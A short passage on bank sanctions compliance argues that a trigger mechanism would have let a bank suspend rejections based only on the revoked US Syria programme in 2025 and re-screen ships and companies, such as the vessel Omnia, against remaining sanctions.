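A trigger would have been more useful when the US revoked its Syria programme in 2025. The bank could then have suspended every rejection instruction based only on that programme and checked each ship or company against the remaining sanctions. It would not have needed to establish who owned the Omnia, because Syrian ownership alone was no longer a reason to refuse.
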